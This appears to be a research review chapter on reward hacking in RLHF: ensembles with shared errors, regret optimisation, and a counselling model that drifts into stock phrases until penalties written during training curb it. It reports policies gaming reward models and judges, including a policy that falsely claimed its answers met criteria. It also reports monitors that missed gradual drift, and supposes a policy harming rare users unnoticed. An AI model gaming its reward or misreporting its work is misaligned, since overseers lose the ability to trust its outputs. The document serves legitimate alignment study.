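The experiment favoured ensembles in one respect, because its comparisons contained no systematic bias that the reward models could all learn. The flipped labels were random, and the other labels came from the gold model, which also defined the truth.

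### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, trained on human comparisons and came to a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 sampled answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

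Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, and each tended to overrate the answers that the others ranked first. Ensembles therefore worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n using the mean score of five separately pretrained models of 3 billion parameters beat the reference policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The rule for combining scores mattered little, though the mean was usually at or near the top and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

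No ensemble eliminated the problem. Training a policy to be helpful raised the share of its answers written as lists to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, and people did not prefer them. Training on summary quality doubled the length of both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the source. Training on factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them.

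Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all five models may make the same mistake, such as overrating length.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

A bias in the comparisons themselves is even harder to detect. If raters favour answers that agree with them, every reward model that predicts their choices well will favour such answers too. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the models' scores can expose a shared error of this kind. Write model j's score as the answer's true value q plus an error e_j. For any amount h,

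q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h)

Suppose five reward models all give an extra point to answers with lists. Their scores would be the same whether people really valued lists that much or all five models were wrong by a point. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the answers other than the models' scores.

Errors in practice are usually shared in part. If each of k models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

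variance of the mean's error = σ² · [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

The table applies these formulas to five models with σ² = 1. Its last column gives the number of fully independent models whose mean would be equally accurate.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
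| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the reward models' errors become more alike, their mean score becomes less accurate while their disagreement falls, so low disagreement is not evidence that an ensemble is accurate. Adding models with correlated errors helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, the mean of an unlimited number of models is only as accurate as the mean of two models with independent errors.

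Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They also compared six ways of using up to five reward models to choose among a small language model's 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the six methods selected a correct one for only 7.5 to 10.8%, and none clearly beat simply averaging the reward models' scores.

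*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a growing ensemble. If a developer trains n reward models by the same process and optimises their mean, the resulting true reward approaches what the developer would get by optimising the average reward that the process produces, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging cancels random differences between training runs, but a bias common to all the runs remains however many models the developer trains.

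New comparisons of the policy's current answers provide some outside evidence. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the reward model over several rounds in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three. However, new labels would not correct a bias that the new labellers share with the original ones. Other reward models are doubtful substitutes for people, since the two that Afrin and Shihab held back as independent checks had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

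### Minimising worst-case regret

A policy trained for the worst case may give up improvements that the reward model has scored correctly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same true rewards. The method needs only one reward model. Any set of true rewards counts as plausible if it differs from the proxy rewards by at most δ in total across all the answers to a prompt.

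Take two answers with proxy rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, let δ be 2, and let p be the probability that the policy gives A. The worst case for expected reward is that the answer the policy gives more often is really worth 2 less, which leaves

p − 2 · (the larger of p and 1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1/2. The policy that maximises worst-case reward therefore tosses a coin, although the reward model ranks A higher.

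Regret is greatest in one of two cases. If A is really worth 3, the policy falls short of the best by 3(1 − p). If B is really worth 2, the policy falls short by 2 − [p + 2(1 − p)] = p. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 3/4. The method is less cautious because a low reward counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks every answer correctly, even if the gaps between its scores are wrong, minimising regret gives at least as much true reward as maximising the worst case. But in Gans's three-answer example, the proxy ranks the worst answer, C, first. There, the regret rule with δ at 0.2 gives C 55% of the time and has an expected true value of 0.625, while the worst-case rule gives C 50% of the time and has an expected true value of 0.65. Both values are well above the 0.4 from maximising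 the proxy without restraint, but below the reference policy's 0.743, because neither rule accounts for how rarely the reference policy gave C.

Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so the training algorithm approximates the regret rule. It adds a bonus to sampled answers that have a high proxy reward but a low probability under the current policy, which makes the policy less likely to concentrate on a few answers. The algorithm also raises δ as the policy moves away from its starting point.

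Wang and colleagues tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a larger reward model as the gold standard and no KL penalty. They built the method on GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The table shows each method's highest gold score, measured as a gain over the starting policy and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL distance (nats) |
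|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, bonus spread over answers, growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, bonus for one answer only | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The advantage depends on the version of the regret method, since the simpler one did worse than plain GRPO. The researchers also used the gold model to choose the initial δ and tune other settings, which a developer could do only with a trustworthy second score. Training still had to stop in time, because the gold score could fall if the policy moved too far.

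The ensembles did worse than a single reward model here, which contradicts the 2023 result. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues compared peak scores, whereas Coste and colleagues mostly compared scores at the end of training. An ensemble that prevents a late decline has an advantage at the end of training even if its peak is no higher.

### Compute and lost improvement

Training five reward models and scoring answers with them takes about five times as much computation as using one model of the same size. Coste and colleagues consider this practical because fine-tuning copies of an existing model takes much less computation than pretraining a larger one. They found little benefit beyond four or five members. The better ensembles in the Google study required five separate pretraining runs, which would take an enormous amount of computation for a large model. Developers can save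 computation by putting several output layers on one shared network, but reward models that share a network probably share more of their errors too. The regret method adds only a few arithmetic operations per answer.

Caution can also limit improvement, because an unfamiliar answer may be excellent. If reward models disagree about it, the penalty for disagreement lowers its score just as it would for a bad answer. In the 2026 experiment, training on worst-case reward achieved less than two-thirds of GRPO's peak gain. In the 2023 experiment with noisy labels, however, the cautious rules matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of KL penalty. The quality of the reward models may explain the difference. The 2023 models were 60 to 75% accurate on held-out comparisons, while the 2026 proxy agreed with its gold model on 85.7% of pairs, so there were probably fewer errors to correct.

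## A counselling model trained on psychologists' preferences

Comparing reward models' scores cannot reveal a mistake they all share, so finding it requires reading the policy's replies. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read samples of these replies throughout training and write penalties for the recurring faults it found. They tested the method on text-based counselling, where users may be vulnerable and no program can check whether a reply is good.

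### Training on the reward model alone

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that its developer had already fine-tuned. The researchers first trained it further to give clinically appropriate replies, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In each step, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations from a private collection of 10,000. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model fitted to about 30,000 samples of clinical psychologists' preferences. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.5%.

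As an outside measure, Baldo and colleagues used the benchmark from *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). A language model plays a patient with a detailed backstory, the policy plays the counsellor, and a judge model rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Baldo and colleagues used 50 patient profiles and a large model, GLM 5.2, as both patient and judge.

The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step. For a rough sense of scale, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 3.68 in the original MindEval rankings and the much weaker Gemma 3 27B scored 3.35, though with a different judge and longer conversations.

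By the end, about 60% of the policy's replies to new conversations began with "Okay", up from almost none. When one person said their irritation with someone "kinda took over", the policy began with "Okay", went back over the person's week, offered three exercises and asked what would feel workable. Another person, asked what had made them smile that day, said they had met their wife after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. The policy asked what she had been like "on that first date".

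About half of the fall in the MindEval score came from one criterion, whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases and templates. That rating dropped from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, while the rating for clinical accuracy and competence dropped only from 3.66 to 3.54.

The same thing happened in creative writing, with a public reward model trained on people's preferences between stories. The score on an outside benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, although the reward model does not score this reasoning. The prompts came from a Reddit forum, and the share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%.

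### Penalties written during training

The remedy, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 conversations, along with each reply's reward-model score and a label showing whether that score is above or below the average for its conversation. GLM 5.2 is instructed to look for flaws in the higher-scoring replies, because the reward model already discourages the flaws in the lower-scoring ones.

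GLM can propose a penalty only if it finds the flaw in at least two conversations. A second check discards proposals that overlap with existing penalties, and each round adds at most one. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then judges every reply in training against the whole list. The reward becomes

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · (number of active penalties that y triggers)

with λ set to 0.5. A reply that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties earns 0.4, so it loses to a plainer reply that scores 1.0. If no sampled reply triggers a penalty in a given step, the system retires it.

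Each penalty works like the one Shapira and colleagues proposed for agreement with false beliefs, except that nobody has to choose the behaviour in advance. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) had already used criteria written during training. A language model wrote these criteria for research reports, including negative ones against tricks such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The written criteria supply most of the reward in that method, whereas in Dynalize the preference model still defines what a good reply is.

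In the counselling run, GLM wrote 20 penalties. The first, at step 5, was for telling people what they had realised before they said so themselves. Later penalties covered asking several questions at once (step 37), conversational filler such as "Okay, so" (step 47) and putting dashes between nearly every clause (step 152). Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as they had without penalties until a penalty covering them took effect. The method can therefore suppress a habit only after it has appeared.

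| Task | Reward | Best outside score | Outside score at step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties add less than the 0.43-point gain in counselling at step 200 suggests, because a developer with access to MindEval could have stopped the first run at its peak of 3.69. The penalised run scored 0.11 points above that peak at its last step and 0.23 above it at its best. It also ended 0.12 below its own peak, so the penalties may have slowed the drift rather than stopped it. Baldo and colleagues did not compare the method with an ensemble or with a stronger KL penalty.

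They also counted how often each policy showed the 20 habits in new conversations. Over 90% of replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone showed at least one. The average was more than four per reply, almost three times the average at the start of training. With penalties, the average was below two, which is probably close to the starting level. Some of this difference is expected, because the penalised policy was trained with penalties based on the same list and judge.

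The habits seem to have raised the reward-model score very little. The policy trained without penalties had more than twice as many of them per reply but scored only 0.08 higher. As in Gans's three-answer example, a policy can lose a lot of true value for a tiny gain in proxy reward.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

In the main runs, the policy wrote one reply to a conversation from the dataset, so the reward model's input never showed the policy repeating itself across replies. Baldo and colleagues also ran a version in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and the reward model's input included the earlier ones. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score still rose and then fell, and several of the same habits appeared, but with penalties added, the score stayed high.

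They also tried to correct the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new comparisons from replies written during training. In each, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these comparisons to the original data, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy's training. The MindEval score rose and then fell, as before. The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.6%, almost the same as the old one's, so test accuracy did not show whether the correction had worked.

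Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new exploits once developers correct the old ones, and they describe the new run's penalties as mostly different. One new penalty, for one-word sign-offs such as "Night.", supports this well because it suggests that a reward model taught to dislike padding had begun to overrate brevity. But other penalties closely resemble the old ones. Both lists include penalties for "stacked multi-part questions", for restating what the person said, and for explaining at length why a symptom or topic matters. The retraining seems to have failed partly because it did not remove the biases it targeted.

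A more aggressive version of the idea has had more success. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to find replies that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. One of the well-known reward models they attacked gave high scores to text without punctuation, and another to replies that only repeated the prompt. They twice added about 1,000 such replies to the training data as rejected answers. Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. The process took three times as much computation, and it misses any bad reply that both reward models score highly.

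*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Policies trained on hardened reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

Fresh labels also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* got its best results in simulations by pooling the labels from every round and restarting from the reference policy each time, because badly overoptimised policies were hard to correct. A little overoptimisation remained after four rounds. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once and collected no new human labels, so their experiment is weak evidence against retraining in general. Still, none of this work has produced a reward model that a policy can optimise indefinitely. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, found that five high-quality reward models still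 had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these biases.

### How far to trust MindEval

MindEval is also a proxy. Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists rate conversations by three models and compared the ratings with those of their automatic judge. The judge and the average psychologist agreed about 67% of the time on how to rank two models with the same patient, where chance would give 50%. Individual psychologists agreed with the average of their colleagues 59 to 68% of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a psychologist, but neither was very reliable on this task.

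That check used Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge. In the Dynalize experiments, GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the results, so the penalised policy might only have learned to produce responses that GLM rates highly. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. Late in training, the penalised policy was ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points under these judges, compared with 0.45 under GLM. Bias in GLM's judging is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, although GLM still simulated every patient.

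A subtler problem is that the penalties and the benchmark target similar faults. GLM's instructions listed length, stacked questions, formulaic openings and templated structure as typical faults to penalise. MindEval has a criterion for formulaic replies, and the researchers used a version of its judge prompt with guidelines on length. The criterion for formulaic replies accounts for about half of the penalised policy's advantage. The policy also led on the other four criteria, by 0.19 to 0.35 points, which is better evidence that the counselling itself improved.

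Four of the five authors work for Sword Health, a health company, and three of them helped create MindEval. Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment because the counselling data and reward model are private, but they could repeat the creative-writing experiment, which used public prompts and a public reward model.

The study involved no real patients, so it cannot show whether drift harms them or whether the penalties protect them. The psychologists who worked on MindEval found its simulated patients too open and too ready to accept suggestions. MindEval also leaves out conversations about imminent self-harm and other crises, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

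The psychologists' preferences may not reflect a single objective. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model replies about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged, so averaging their ratings could favour a counselling approach that none of them would endorse. Baldo and colleagues do not report that psychologists reviewed the penalties, some of which involve clinical judgement, such as how much of a person's words to reflect back.

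### Drift that the second model cannot see

The policy can also learn to exploit the judge that applies the penalties. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy, trained on a language model's verdicts, that increasingly claimed its answers met the criteria even when they lacked the explanation the user had asked for. The judge could give these answers high scores. A counselling policy might similarly learn to keep a penalised habit in a form that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. GLM could then write a new penalty, but only if it detected the habit in its new form.

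Language models can miss gradual drift. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, and recorded when a small policy began to exploit them. Monitors that examined each training step in isolation missed three of the six cases, all in the runs on health questions. An agent that compared early replies with late ones found all six. GLM reads one batch at a time, so it may also miss such drift, though seeing 32 replies together helps it detect repetition.

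Some faults show only over several replies. A psychologist who rated conversations for MindEval complained that the models "kept patients in their comfort zone" and so reinforced avoidance. Each reply in such a conversation could seem kind and sensible, but GLM's instructions require every penalised flaw to be one that a judge can detect from a single reply and the conversation before it. Most of the 20 counselling penalties concern length and manner, and none concerns endorsing a harmful belief. Either the policy did not endorse harmful beliefs or GLM did not recognise when it did.

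Rare harms would be even harder to penalize. Suppose that 2% of conversations involve people whose preferences reward harmful replies, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, and that the policy learns to harm only them. GLM needs evidence from at least two of the 16 conversations in its sample to write a penalty, and only about 4% of samples would include two such people. Over 40 rounds it would probably get at least one chance to write the penalty, but the penalty would soon disappear. Even if the retirement rule counts all 32 conversations in a batch, the batch has a 52% chance (0.98^32) of including no such person, in which case nothing triggers the penalty and the system retires it. Developers could keep penalties for serious harms on the list permanently, which would only add some work for the judge.
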